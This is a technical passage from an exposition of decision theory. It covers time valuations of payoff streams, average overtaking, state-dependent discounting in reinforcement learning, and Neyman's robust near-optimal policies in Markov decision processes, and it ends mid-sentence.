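The overtaking criterion takes this third course. It ranks g strictly above h if, from some period on, the running total of g exceeds that of h by at least some fixed positive amount. No valuation reproduces all these rankings. If w_1 is zero, the valuation gives (1, 0, 0, ...) the same value as the stream of zeros, although the first stream overtakes the second. If w_1 is positive, the valuation fails on exchanges that lose 1 in period 1 and gain 2 in period t. The running total is 1 from period t on, so the criterion ranks the exchange as an improvement for every t. But its value is −w_1 + 2w_t, which is negative for late enough t because the weights shrink to zero.

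A weaker version, the catching-up criterion, requires only that g be at least as good as h if, for every positive amount, g's running total eventually stays less than that amount below h's. A valuation satisfies this criterion if and only if it is patient. Patient valuations can satisfy it because they may assign equal value to the two streams.

Because of the unranked pairs, even simple decision problems can lack an overtaking-optimal policy. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) gives an example with two choices in period 1. One yields (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and the other (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). If c is between 0 and 2, the difference between the running totals alternates forever between 2 − c and −c, so neither stream overtakes the other. Patient valuations do rank the two, but they assign both a value of 1 per period, however large c is.

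### Axioms for decision processes without discounting

Average overtaking avoids both problems in this example. It averages the differences between the running totals, which gives 1 − c here, so the first choice is best exactly when c is at most 1. A similar criterion, 0-discount optimality, compares total discounted payoffs as the discount rate falls to zero, without multiplying them by r as u_r does. In finite Markov decision processes, the two criteria have the same optimal policies.

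Jonsson derives average overtaking from strong Pareto, a compensation principle, and the rule that adding the same stream to two others preserves their ranking. Under the compensation principle, the decision maker is indifferent between a stream and the same stream postponed by one period, with the stream's long-run average received in the first period. In the example, the second stream is the first one postponed, with c as compensation. The first stream averages 1, so the right compensation is 1.

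The same idea ranks any two streams g and h that come from stationary policies and have equal long-run averages. Let σ be the stream of running totals of g − h. Then g − h equals σ minus a copy of σ postponed by one period, so comparing g with h is the same as comparing σ with its postponed copy. By the compensation principle, postponing σ lowers its value by exactly its long-run average, so g is at least as good as h when the long-run average of σ is not negative. If the long-run averages of g and h differ, the stream with the higher average is better.

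Jonsson gives a second set of axioms, which includes equal treatment and stationarity. It also needs a continuity assumption and the assumption that the decision maker can compare all streams from stationary policies. He admits that he introduced these two assumptions out of necessity, not for a normative or economic reason, so the compensation principle is the better foundation. He leaves open whether the five more basic axioms in this set also force average overtaking when the decision maker can use non-stationary policies.

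Average overtaking does not correspond to any valuation, because it violates Wold's condition in the same way as the council that used period 1 to break ties. The value of its sensitivity to one-off gains depends on how one measures a loss. If c is a million and the discount rate is one billionth, choosing the wrong stream loses almost a million in total but only about 0.001 per period. Someone who accepts any policy within 0.01 per period of the best would ignore that loss. Neyman's approach measures losses per period, so it suits decision makers who care more about a lasting rate of return than a large one-off gain.

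### Discounting that depends on the state

All these axioms take the payoffs as given. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts instead from preferences over prospects, each a current state paired with a policy to follow from there. Reinforcement learning trains software agents to maximise rewards, usually with a fixed discount factor, and Pitis asks whether rationality requires the factor to be fixed.

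Four of his seven axioms are standard conditions for expected utility. The others require indifference between policies that produce the same random process, agreement between the ranking of future policies before and after an action, and a negligible effect of what happens after a sufficiently distant date. The second of these, dynamic consistency, is similar to stationarity. For any state s and action a, utility before the action and expected utility after it must rank future policies identically. Because both are expected utilities, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

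U(s, a, then π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of π from the next state)

The constant R is the reward and the multiple Γ is the discount factor. Koopmans's stationarity makes this factor the same everywhere, but Pitis's axioms let it depend on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 in some states, as long as there is discounting in the long run. If a process alternates between states with factors of 1.2 and 0.5, the weights on successive periods are proportional to 1, 1.2, 0.6, 0.72, 0.36 and so on. Period 2 has more weight than period 1, which violates the time value of money principle. A policy that visits different states would produce different weights, so no single valuation describes this decision maker.

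Earlier axiom systems kept the factor at or below 1 by assuming that every sequence of states and actions has a bounded utility. If an action with a factor above 1 could precede a sequence any number of times, the utility would grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't repeat the same opening pawn move.

Pitis illustrates the difference with three parallel paths along a cliff, worth 100, 0 and 50, where a walker can jump down but not climb back up. Fitting a fixed discount factor of 0.9 to the best continuations gives two of the paths values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order. Pitis proves that rewards can always be chosen so that a process with a fixed factor has the right optimal policy and gives it the right value, but the values of other policies, and their order, may still be wrong. A fixed discount factor is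 therefore a safer simplification when one will find the exact optimum than when one will settle for a policy close to it.

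## Small errors in a preference and robust approximate optimisation

How much harm a slight error in a valuation can do depends on how we measure the error. Neyman uses the sup distance, the largest difference between the weights that two valuations give to any single period:

d(u, w) = the maximum, over all periods t, of |u(e_t) − w(e_t)|

By this measure, the averages u_100 and u_200 are close. The first gives a weight of 0.01 to each of the first 100 periods, and the second gives 0.005 to each of the first 200. The weights differ by 0.005 in each of the first 200 periods and agree after that, so the sup distance is 0.005. But the absolute differences add up to 1, and the two valuations disagree sharply about some streams. A stream that pays 1 for 100 periods and then 0 is worth 1 under u_100 and 0.5 under u_200.

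### Why use such a coarse measure?

Robustness would be trivial if we instead measured distance by the sum of the differences in weight. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and these differences add up to at most 0.01, the value of every stream changes by at most 0.01. The best plan under one valuation is then within 0.02 of optimal under the other, whatever streams are feasible. This would not help someone unsure whether to average over 100 periods or 200, because u_100 and u_200 are far apart by this measure.

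A coarser notion of closeness counts more valuations as close to a given one, so a plan that does well under all close valuations is safe against more errors. Neyman chooses the coarsest notion under which the value of a payoff of 1 in any given period varies continuously. Anything coarser would treat some valuations as arbitrarily close even though their values for a payoff of 1 in, say, period 3 differ by a fixed amount.

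In his 2026 paper, Neyman also interprets the sup distance economically, as the most that two valuations can differ on a total payoff of 1, however it is spread over the periods. The valuations u_100 and u_200 differ by at most 0.005 per unit of total payoff. The stream in the example pays 100 units, which accounts for the difference of 0.5.

### Limits of valuations

The bound w_t ≤ 1/t holds for every valuation, whether or not it is impatient. After period 100, the weights of any two valuations therefore differ by at most 0.01 in each period. Comparing the first 100 weights is enough to determine whether two valuations are within 0.01 of each other in every period.

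This makes the space of valuations compact, which here means that every sequence of valuations has a subsequence that converges to a valuation:

1. **Make each weight converge.** The first weights all lie between 0 and 1, so we can choose a subsequence along which they converge. From it we choose a further subsequence along which the second weights converge, and so on. The first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on form a subsequence along which the weight on every period converges.
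2. **Build the limit.** The limiting weights never increase and add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, we assign the missing weight β to any patient valuation. The result is a valuation by Theorem 3.
3. **Check the distance.** Take any margin, such as 0.01. Beyond period 100 the weights never differ by more than this, and the first 100 weights are all eventually within 0.01 of their limits. The subsequence therefore converges in the sup distance.

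The proof would fail if weights could increase over time. Linear functions that each put all their weight on a different period are at a sup distance of 1 from one another, so a sequence of them has no convergent subsequence. The proof would also fail if we measured distance by the sum of the absolute differences between weights, because any two of the averages u_1, u_2, u_4, u_8, ... would then be at least 1 apart.

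The set of impatient valuations is not compact, since the averages u_n have no impatient limit. The abstract of *Continuous-time stochastic games* describes the same problem for discounting, where some of the "mass" may be pushed to infinity. Patient valuations and mixtures supply the missing limits, and each of them is arbitrarily close to impatient valuations. If we replace the patient part of a mixture with u_n, the result is impatient and at most β/n from the original mixture, where β is the distant weight. For β = 0.3 and n = 1,000, the distance is at most 0.0003.

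All patient valuations are at distance zero from one another because they give every period zero weight. This is true even though one of them values the earlier stream of ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s at 0 and another values it at 1. In general, any two valuations with the same weights are at distance zero, and both assign the value w_1g_1 + w_2g_2 + ... + βL to any stream whose payoffs converge to L.

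An impatient valuation is at distance w_1 from the patient ones, because its first weight is its largest. This distance is 1/n for u_n and r for u_r. Someone who knows only that no single period has a weight above 0.01 can therefore describe their preference as an impatient valuation within 0.01 of a patient one.

### Near-optimal everywhere, with a stable value

Let F be the set of feasible streams, and let v(F) be the best value attainable under v (more precisely, the least upper bound, since there may be no best stream). A stream f in F is an ε-optimiser for v if v(f) ≥ v(F) − ε. It is a robust ε-optimiser at v if there is some δ > 0 such that

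u(f) ≥ w(F) − ε for all valuations u and w within δ of v.

When u and w are the same valuation, the condition requires f to be within ε of the best attainable value under every valuation in the neighbourhood. The condition must also hold when u and w differ, so u(f) ≥ w(F) − ε ≥ w(f) − ε. The same holds with u and w exchanged, so the value of f varies by at most ε across the neighbourhood. The best attainable value also varies by at most ε.

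Neither demand implies the other. In Neyman's Example 2, the only feasible stream is one whose running averages never converge, such as the stream of ever longer blocks. With no alternatives, it is the best feasible stream under every valuation. But its value is 0.94 under the average over 46,655 periods and 0.05 under the average over 823,542 periods, although the two valuations are only 0.00002 apart.

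Neyman argues that an unstable value matters even when the decision maker has nothing to choose, because the problem may be part of a larger one in which they have to estimate what this part is worth. Suppose an investor can choose between the stream of blocks and a perpetuity of 0.5. The perpetuity falls 0.44 short of the best under the shorter average, and the stream of blocks falls 0.45 short under the longer one. Neither option is near-optimal under both averages, because the value of the stream of blocks is unstable.

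Example 1 has a stable best value but no stream that is near-optimal throughout a neighbourhood. Each feasible stream pays 1 or −1 in every period, and its running average keeps swinging between values close to −1 and close to 1. Under an impatient valuation, a stream that pays 1 for a very long time before its swings begin is worth almost 1.

Neyman credits the following argument for patient valuations to the mathematician Bruno Ziliotto. We divide time into the same ever longer blocks as before and colour them in rotation with 100 colours. The colours' weights sum to 1, so at least one colour has a weight of at most 0.01. The stream that pays −1 in the blocks of that colour and 1 in all others is feasible, and it is worth at least 0.98. With enough colours, the value is as close to 1 as we like. A similar argument covers mixtures, so the best value is 1 under every valuation.

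However, no single stream in this set is safe, because each has a running average close to −1 at arbitrarily late dates. Every neighbourhood of a patient valuation therefore contains an average u_n under which the chosen stream is worth almost 2 less than the best one.

### When the valuation is impatient

These failures occur only when some weight falls on the distant future. Neyman's Proposition 4 shows that if payoffs are bounded and v is impatient, every ε-optimiser for v is a robust ε′-optimiser at v for every ε′ above ε. The proof uses the fact that the weights of v sum to 1.

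Suppose all feasible payoffs lie between −K and K, and choose a small number η > 0. Since v is impatient, there is an n such that v gives periods after n a total weight of less than η. Let δ = η/n. If a valuation u is within δ of v, their weights differ by at most η in total over the first n periods. So u gives those periods a total weight of at least 1 − 2η, and later periods at most 2η. For any feasible stream h, the first n periods contribute at most Kη to the difference between u(h) and v(h), and later periods contribute at most K(η + 2η). The two values therefore differ by at most 4Kη.

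If f is an ε-optimiser for v, then u(f) ≥ v(f) − 4Kη ≥ v(F) − ε − 4Kη ≥ w(F) − ε − 8Kη for all u and w within δ of v. We can make 8Kη as small as we like by choosing η small enough, which proves the proposition.

However, δ depends on v. Suppose each period's weight may be wrong by up to 0.001. At a discount rate of 10 percent, such errors can move about 5 percent of the total weight into the very distant future. At 1 percent they can move about 33 percent, and at 0.1 percent they can move all of it, because no period's original weight exceeds 0.001.

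For a decision maker with a low discount rate, the safe margin around their valuation may therefore be far smaller than their uncertainty about it. Neyman considers robustness at impatient valuations secondary to his theory. The difficult task is to find plans that remain good as the discount rate falls to zero, which amounts to robustness at valuations that are not impatient.

The definition gives the same robust ε-optimisers if we consider only the impatient valuations within δ of v. This answers the possible objection that only impatient valuations describe anyone's real preferences. If a valuation has some distant weight, we can replace its patient part by an average u_n. By choosing large n at which f has a high or low running average, we come as close as we like to the highest or lowest value that f can have. So if f passes the test for all nearby impatient valuations, it also passes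 for the other nearby valuations.

### A perpetuity that is never the best

An example of robustness at a patient valuation is Neyman's comparison of the perpetuity of 1 with streams that pay 2 for a limited time. Let f^k be the stream that pays 2 in period 1 and in each of the first k even periods, and 0 otherwise, so f^3 is (2, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, ...). Suppose the decision maker has an impatient valuation and knows only that every weight is below 0.01.

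As k grows, the value of f^k rises towards 2w_1 + 2(w_2 + w_4 + w_6 + ...). This limit lies between two bounds:

- Since 2w_2 ≥ w_2 + w_3, 2w_4 ≥ w_4 + w_5 and so on, the payments in even periods are worth at least 1 − w_1. The limit is therefore at least 1 + w_1, and some f^k is better than the perpetuity.
- By the time value of money principle, (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) is worth at most 1. No f^k is therefore worth more than 1 + 2w_1, which is below 1.02.

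So the perpetuity is always within 0.02 of the best, though not exactly optimal under any of the permitted valuations. Every other stream does badly under some of them. For example, f^500 is worth 0.001 under the average over a million periods. For any f^k, the shortfall exceeds 0.99 when the average covers enough periods.

If we replace 0.01 with a smaller bound on the weights, the possible loss from choosing the perpetuity shrinks in proportion. The perpetuity is therefore a robust ε-optimiser at every patient valuation for every ε > 0. But someone who insists on an exact optimum would never choose it. At a fixed discount rate between 0 and 1, they would find no optimum, because f^(k+1) is always slightly better than f^k.

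A robust ε-optimiser at a patient valuation is an ε-optimiser for all sufficiently long averages and all sufficiently low discount rates. Earlier work on very patient decision makers looked for plans that do well under both families, and Neyman presents his definition as a unified view of that work.

The sup distance ignores some useful information. Suppose someone knows that they discount exponentially at a rate between 1 and 2 percent. They should prefer f^500 to the perpetuity, since f^500 is worth between 1.015 and 1.030 throughout that range. But every patient valuation is within 0.01 of discounting at 1 percent, so f^500 is not safe at that distance. A robust plan is most useful to someone who doesn't trust the form of their discounting formula, and it may be needlessly cautious for someone who is unsure only of the rate.

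### Guaranteed value and hoped-for value

Neyman's Proposition 3 gives a test for whether a robust ε-optimiser exists at v for every ε > 0. It compares two numbers:

- The guaranteed value is the highest value that the decision maker can secure, or come arbitrarily close to securing, by choosing one stream and a neighbourhood of v before learning which valuation in that neighbourhood is the true one.
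- The hoped-for value is what remains of the best value under the most favourable nearby valuation as the neighbourhood shrinks to v.

The guaranteed value is at most v(F), which is at most the hoped-for value. Robust ε-optimisers exist at v for every ε exactly when these two values are equal. Worst-case optimisation over a neighbourhood would use only the guaranteed value. In the three examples so far, the values at a patient valuation are as follows.

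| Feasible streams | Guaranteed value | Hoped-for value |
|---|---|---|
| The perpetuity of 1 and every f^k | 1 | 1 |
| Only the stream of ever longer blocks | 0 | 1 |
| The streams of 1s and −1s in Example 1 | −1 | 1 |

To see why equality is enough, let a be the common value. Some feasible stream f is worth at least a − ε/2 throughout one neighbourhood, and no feasible stream is worth more than a + ε/2 anywhere in another. Under every valuation in both neighbourhoods, f is therefore within ε of the best value. Conversely, a robust ε-optimiser guarantees at least v(F) − ε, and by its definition the hoped-for value is at most v(F) + ε. If one exists for every ε, the guaranteed and hoped-for values must both equal v(F).

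The same reasoning gives Proposition 2: if robust ε-optimisers exist at v for every ε, the best attainable value is continuous there. Example 1 shows that the converse is false. Its best value is 1 everywhere, and therefore continuous, but any fixed stream can still fail badly. So finding that the optimal value barely changes at slightly different discount rates isn't enough to establish robustness. One also has to check how the original plan performs at those rates.

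The failures shrink in proportion to the distant weight β. For a mixture with β = 0.3, for instance, the stream of blocks has a gap of 0.3 between its guaranteed and hoped-for values. Someone who tolerates a loss of 0.3 could accept the stream, but not someone who tolerates only 0.1.

### One margin and finitely many plans

So far, δ and the robust stream could depend on the valuation. Neyman's Theorem 4 shows that if a bounded feasible set has a robust ε-optimiser at every valuation, then some finite list of feasible streams contains one for each valuation. The theorem also shows that if the feasible set is convex, the decision maker can choose a robust ε-optimiser that varies continuously with the valuation.

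Neyman's proof covers the space of valuations with finitely many neighbourhoods. The following version of the argument also gives a single margin of error for all valuations, which his 2026 definition of robustness requires. A radius is safe at v if some feasible stream f satisfies u(f) ≥ w(F) − ε for all u and w whose distance from v is less than that radius.

1. **Find one safe radius.** If ρ is safe at v, then ρ/2 is safe at every valuation within ρ/2 of v, because the smaller neighbourhood lies inside the larger one. Now suppose no radius were safe everywhere. For each n there would be a valuation v_n at which 1/n is not safe. By compactness, a subsequence would converge to some valuation v, which has a safe radius ρ. Late members of the subsequence would be within ρ/2 of v, so ρ/2 would be safe there, and so would the smaller radius 1/n. This is a contradiction, so some δ is safe at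 every valuation.
2. **Make the list.** Choose any valuation v_1, then a valuation v_2 at least δ away from it, then v_3 at least δ away from both, and continue for as long as possible. This must stop, because an endless list of valuations at least δ apart would have no convergent subsequence. When it stops, every valuation is closer than δ to some v_i. The streams f_1, ..., f_k that are safe around v_1, ..., v_k form the required list.
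3. **Blend the streams.** For each valuation v, let α_i be δ − d(v, v_i) if this is positive and 0 otherwise. At least one α_i is positive. Divide them all by their sum, and use the results as the shares of f_1, ..., f_k in a blend f_v. The shares change continuously with v, and so does f_v.
4. **Check the blend.** A stream has a positive share only if v is closer than δ to its v_i. Finitely many streams are involved, so all of them satisfy u(f_i) ≥ w(F) − ε for every u and w in some small neighbourhood of v. Since u is linear, the value of the blend is the average of their values, and it satisfies the same inequality. If F is convex, the blend is feasible.

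(The neighbourhood in step 4 is the overlap of the neighbourhoods around the relevant v_i. The printed proof first describes it as the set of valuations at which exactly the same streams have a positive share, which need not contain all valuations close to v.)

Because the list is finite, a decision maker could prepare every plan on it before knowing how to weigh time, then choose among them. The theorem gives no estimate of how many plans this takes or how large δ is. Both depend on the feasible set and on ε.

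### Why an exact optimum has to jump

The second conclusion of Theorem 4 fails for exact optimisation even in very simple problems. Neyman gives an example in which the decision maker acts only once. They can take 1 now and 0 in every later period, or 0 now and 1 in every later period. Under an impatient valuation, the first option is worth w_1 and the second is worth 1 − w_1. The only optimum is the first option if w_1 is above 1/2 and the second if w_1 is below 1/2.

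Someone who always chooses the exact optimum therefore has to switch completely from one plan to the other at w_1 = 1/2. If their estimate of w_1 moves from 0.499 to 0.501, they switch, although the plans differ in value by only 0.002 at either estimate. Neyman points out that this jump occurs however we measure the distance between strategies, because each side of 1/2 has only one optimal strategy and the two are different.

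A decision maker who accepts a small loss can avoid the jump by tossing a biased coin. Let the probability of taking 1 now be 0 if w_1 is at most 1/2 − η, rise in a straight line to 1 at 1/2 + η, and stay at 1 above that. Suppose w_1 = 1/2 + x, with x between 0 and η. Taking 1 now is then better by 2x, and the decision maker fails to do so with probability (η − x)/(2η). The expected loss is

2x · (η − x)/(2η) = x(η − x)/η

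which is largest at x = η/2, where it equals η/4. By symmetry, the same bound holds below 1/2. To keep the loss within 0.01, the decision maker can set η = 0.04 and randomise whenever w_1 is between 0.46 and 0.54. At w_1 = 0.52, for example, they take 1 now with probability 0.75 and lose 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 in expectation.

Under this rule, an error of 0.001 in w_1 changes the probability by at most 1.25 percentage points. Halving the permitted loss doubles the rate at which the probability must change with w_1. In the extreme case of exact optimisation, no loss is permitted and the probability jumps.

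The example also shows why the second conclusion needs convexity. Without randomisation, the decision maker would have only two streams to choose from, and a choice that varies continuously would have to stay with one of them. Either stream loses almost 1 under some valuations. The first conclusion still holds, because the two streams form a sufficient finite list. The bank that wants to adjust its portfolio gradually as the yield curve moves could blend by holding part of one portfolio and part of another, if its regulatory limits allow the combination.

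### Why every valuation has to be checked

Theorem 4 requires a robust ε-optimiser at every valuation, and checking only the impatient and patient valuations is not enough. For example, the perpetuity of 1 and the streams f^k have robust ε-optimisers at all impatient and patient valuations, but not at mixtures of them.

Suppose v gives half its weight to period 1 and half to a patient valuation. The perpetuity and every f^k are worth 1 under v, since f^k pays 2 in period 1 and nothing in the distant future. If we replace the patient half by the average u_n for some large even n, and let k = n/2, then f^k is worth 2 under the first half and slightly more than 1 under the second, or just over 1.5 in total. The best attainable value therefore jumps from 1 to more than 1.5 between valuations that are arbitrarily close.

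No finite list can deal with all these valuations either. Once n is far greater than every k in the list, each listed stream is worth hardly more than 1, so the best of them is almost 0.5 short. This happens because the decision maker can postpone the end of the payments but never avoid it. The gap closes if we add the stream that pays 2 in period 1 and in every even period forever, because its running total is never below that of any other stream in the set.

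Neyman's Proposition 5 shows that failures of this kind can occur at any valuation with a positive distant weight, and can be confined to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of it. Given such a valuation u and any neighbourhood of it, he constructs a bounded feasible set with three properties. The best value is discontinuous at u, it is continuous at every valuation outside the neighbourhood, and there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every finite list of streams, some impatient valuation puts none of them within ε of the best value. The payoffs in each stream converge, so each stream's value varies continuously with the valuation.

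He starts with a stream whose payoffs keep swinging and cuts it off at later and later dates. The best of the cut-off streams is good under averages of some lengths and poor under others, which produces the discontinuity. He then adds finitely many streams that contribute nothing under u but are so good outside the neighbourhood that the cut-off streams no longer matter there. Testing only valuations outside the neighbourhood would therefore not reveal the discontinuity. The rules of a finite Markov decision process prevent such discontinuities at every valuation, as Neyman proves by constructing a robust policy.

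## Robust policies in a finite Markov decision process

A finite Markov decision process has a robust ε-optimiser at every valuation, for every ε > 0 and any initial state, including a random one (Neyman 2023, Theorem 5). The feasible set F consists of the streams of expected payoffs that the decision maker's policies produce. Since F is convex, Theorem 4 also implies that finitely many policies are enough for all valuations, and that the decision maker can choose a policy that varies continuously with the valuation.

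A finite Markov decision process cannot generate the problematic feasible sets of the previous section. One of those sets contained, for every k, the stream f^k that pays 2 in period 1 and in the first k even periods, but not the stream in which these payments continue forever. With finitely many states, a decision maker who can prolong the payments for any number of rounds must be able to return to an earlier state, and can therefore repeat the same loop forever. Similarly, if a finite process allows ever longer runs of 1s, it also allows a run that never ends, so the decision maker never has to accept a stream whose running average oscillates between −1 and 1.

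### Building the policy

Neyman's proof shows how to find a robust policy at a valuation v with weights w_1, w_2, ... and distant weight β:

1. Find a Blackwell-optimal stationary policy, which is optimal at every sufficiently small discount rate, and calculate the long-run value V(s) of each state s.
2. Choose a cutoff date T by which the weight on a single period has become very small.
3. Let R = 1 − (w_1 + ... + w_{T−1}) be the weight that remains at the cutoff. Plan the first T − 1 periods as if the process ended at T with a final payoff of R·V(s), where s is the state at that date. To do this, find the best action for each state in period T − 1, then in period T − 2, and so on back to period 1.
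4. From period T onwards, follow the stationary policy.

The result is a Markov policy that becomes stationary at the cutoff.

In the fishery, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to fish lightly when the stock is healthy and rest when it is depleted. This policy is optimal at every discount rate below 0.2, and its long-run value is 2 from either state because a depleted stock eventually recovers. Suppose the community gives half its weight to period 1 and half to a patient valuation. With a healthy stock and T = 2, the final payoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1 whatever happens to the stock. Heavy fishing in period 1 is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, and light fishing only 2. The community should fish heavily once and then let the stock recover if necessary. If we replace the patient valuation with an average over n periods, the recovery time slightly lowers the plan's value, to about 3 − 1/n for large n.

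### Work or cash

Mistakes can be irreversible in the next process. In state H, the decision maker can "work", which pays 0.6 and keeps the process in H, or "cash", which pays 1 and moves it to state L. State L pays 0.4 in every period forever. At discount rate r, working forever is worth 0.6 and cashing at once is worth 0.4 + 0.6r. Working forever is better whenever r is below 1/3, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy. The long-run values are therefore 0.6 in H and 0.4 in L.

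Suppose the valuation gives weights of 0.4 to period 1, 0.3 to period 2 and 0.3 to the distant future. The cutoff can be T = 3, with R = 0.3. In period 2, working in H is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, and cashing is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42, so cashing is better. State L is worth 0.24 in period 2. In period 1, working is worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.42 = 0.66, and cashing is worth 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64, so the best plan is to work once and then cash.

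If the first weight falls to 0.38 and the missing 0.02 moves to the distant future, the same plan is still the best:

| Plan | Weights 0.4 and 0.3, β = 0.3 | Weights 0.38 and 0.3, β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at once | 0.640 | 0.628 |
| Work once, then cash | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| Always work | 0.600 | 0.600 |

No stationary policy does as well as working once and then cashing. Even a randomised stationary policy, which cashes with the same probability in every period spent in H, has a value of at most 0.641 at the original weights.

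We can find the safe margin directly in this example. Under a valuation u with weights u_1, u_2, ..., working once and then cashing is worth 0.4 + 0.2u_1 + 0.6u_2. This plan beats cashing at once as long as u_2 is more than two-thirds of u_1. It is still optimal if every weight is within 0.02 of the original, though cashing at once can tie with it at the edge of this range. Its value lies between 0.644 and 0.676, so it is a robust ε-optimiser with ε = 0.032 and δ = 0.02. Almost all of this ε comes from the change in the plan's value, not from the possibility that another plan is better.

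### The cutoff and endless delay

The cutoff prevents endless delay when infinitely many periods have positive weight. In Flesch and colleagues' switching example, the decision maker always gains by waiting one more period before switching to the higher payoff of 1.5, so no policy is optimal.

The long-run value is 1.5 both before and after switching, so the final payoff at the cutoff gives no reason to switch early. The decision maker waits until period T and then follows the stationary policy, which switches immediately. The later the cutoff, the closer this combined policy comes to the best attainable value.

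If only finitely many periods have positive weight, as in the work-or-cash example, an exact optimum exists. Neyman notes that one policy then works for every ε, and only the size of the neighbourhood depends on ε.

### Why long averages settle near the long-run value

The proof that the constructed policy is robust relies on two facts. For every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, over every horizon of N periods or more and from every state s:

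- the stationary policy's expected average payoff is at least V(s) − ε;
- no policy's expected average payoff exceeds V(s) + ε.

Neyman says that both follow easily from Blackwell optimality. One way to derive them, for payoffs between 0 and 1, starts from the best attainable discounted value v_r(s) at a discount rate r. For any action in state s,

r × payoff + (1 − r) × expected v_r(next state) ≤ v_r(s).

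As r falls to zero, v_r approaches V, so the inequality implies that no action increases the expected long-run value. If we add up the inequality over n periods and divide by rn, we find that the expected average payoff is at most

(average of the expected v_r in periods 2 to n + 1) + 1/(rn).

We choose r small enough that v_r is within ε/2 of V in every state. The first term is then at most V(s) + ε/2, because the expected long-run value never rises. The second term is at most ε/2 once n is large enough, which proves the second fact. Under the Blackwell-optimal policy, the inequality is an equality for every small r, and the same calculation proves the first fact.

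### From long averages to unknown weights

The decision maker doesn't know exactly how the true valuation distributes its weight after the cutoff. Lemma 1 of Neyman (2026) shows that this matters little if the weights never increase and the first is small.

Suppose the payoffs x_1, x_2, ... are at most M in size, and their average over every horizon of N periods or more is at least a − η, where a is also at most M in size. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... ≥ 0 be weights with a sum Λ of at most 1. If (N − 1)·λ_1·(2M + η) < ε − η, then

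λ_1x_1 + λ_2x_2 + ... ≥ Λa − ε.

Summation by parts splits the left-hand side into running averages, as for impatient valuations, except that the shares now add up to Λ. The averages over fewer than N periods have a combined share of at most (N − 1)λ_1, and each is at most 2M + η below a − η. The other averages are at least a − η. The total is therefore at least Λ(a − η) − (N − 1)λ_1(2M + η), which gives the result. An upper bound follows in the same way.

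For example, with M = 1, N = 100, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the lemma applies if λ_1 is below about 0.00005. The lemma allows Λ to be less than 1 because it must apply to the part of a valuation after the cutoff.

### Why the policy is robust

Take payoffs between 0 and 1. As the previous section explained, it is enough to check the impatient valuations near v.

1. Choose N for the margin ε, and let θ be a number such that (N − 1)·θ·(2 + ε) < ε. The lemma then turns a margin of ε in the long averages into a margin of 2ε in value, provided that the first weight is below θ.
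2. Choose T so that w_T < θ. Then choose δ so small that Tδ < ε and w_T + δ < θ.
3. Let u be an impatient valuation within δ of v. Over the first T − 1 periods, its weights differ from those of v by less than ε in total. Using u instead of v therefore changes the value of these payoffs by less than ε. It also changes the weight that remains at the cutoff by less than ε.
4. From period T onwards, the weights of u never increase, and the first of them is below θ. Let Λ be their sum and s the state at the cutoff. By the lemma, the stationary policy makes these periods worth at least Λ·V(s) − 2ε, and no policy makes them worth more than Λ·V(s) + 2ε.
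5. Let r* be the expected value, under v, of a policy's payoffs before the cutoff plus R·V(s). The errors in steps 3 and 4 add up to at most 4ε. Any policy's value under u is therefore at most its r* + 4ε, and the constructed policy's value is at least its r* − 4ε.

Steps 3 and 4 of the construction maximise r*, so the constructed policy's value under any nearby valuation is at most 8ε below the best value attainable under any other nearby valuation. Since ε was arbitrary, this proves Theorem 5.

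Neyman requires a later cutoff, after which the weights on individual periods have a small sum, but the argument above only requires w_T to be small. The difference is large when discounting is slow. At a rate of one millionth per period, the remaining weights sum to less than 0.01 only after about 4.6 million periods, whereas T can be 1 if θ is above one millionth, so the decision maker can follow the stationary policy from the start.

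The proof's margin δ is very conservative. In the work-or-cash example with ε = 0.01, no policy's average over 40 or more periods exceeds the long-run value by more than 0.01, so N = 40 and θ is about 0.00013. The proof then guarantees a loss of at most 0.08 if each weight is wrong by less than 0.00013. Direct calculation shows that an error of 0.05 in each weight, almost 400 times as large, keeps the loss within the same bound.

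In other processes, the margin has to be tiny. Suppose a machine pays 1 per period, breaks down with probability 0.001 after each period, and pays 0 once broken. Its long-run value is 0, but its expected average payoff is 0.63 over 1,000 periods and falls to 0.01 only after about 100,000. For ε = 0.01, a neighbourhood of a patient valuation must therefore exclude averages over much shorter horizons, so δ can't be much larger than 0.00001. Even a decision maker who discounts at 0.1 percent per period has a horizon only about as long as the machine's expected life. The more slowly a process changes, the smaller the discount rate must be before one can treat it as zero.

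### An error in the printed recursion

Before the proof, Neyman summarises the backward calculation as a recursion. It starts from v_T = V and gives each earlier state the value

v_t = the maximum over actions of w_t × payoff + (1 − w_1 − ... − w_t) × expected v_{t+1}.

The remaining weight belongs in the last step, t = T − 1, because V measures payoffs per period. But v_{T−1} already includes this weight, so multiplying by it again at earlier dates underweights the future.

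In the work-or-cash example, the recursion gives the correct period-2 values of 0.42 for H and 0.24 for L. In period 1, it multiplies both by 0.6. Working then appears to be worth 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.492, and cashing appears to be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.544. The recursion therefore selects cashing in period 1, which is worth 0.64, although working is worth 0.66.

The loss can be much larger when the calculation covers more periods. Suppose each of the first 50 periods has a weight of 0.01 and the distant future has a weight of 0.5. Working forever is then best, with a value of 0.6. A decision maker who follows the printed recursion would work for 33 periods and cash during the 34th, for a value of only 0.472.

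The proof uses the correct payoff r*, so the theorem is unaffected. The recursion would be correct if it started from v_T = R·V and left out the factor in front of the expected v_{t+1}.

### Random streams and an even lottery

Theorem 5 evaluates a policy by its stream of expected payoffs. If a decision maker instead values each possible stream and then takes the expectation of those values, the result may be undefined, because most patient valuations are not measurable.

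Neyman therefore uses two bounds. For a stream g, let u_low(g) be the lowest value that g can have under any valuation with the same weights as u, and u_high(g) the highest. If these weights are u_1, u_2, ... and the distant weight is β, then

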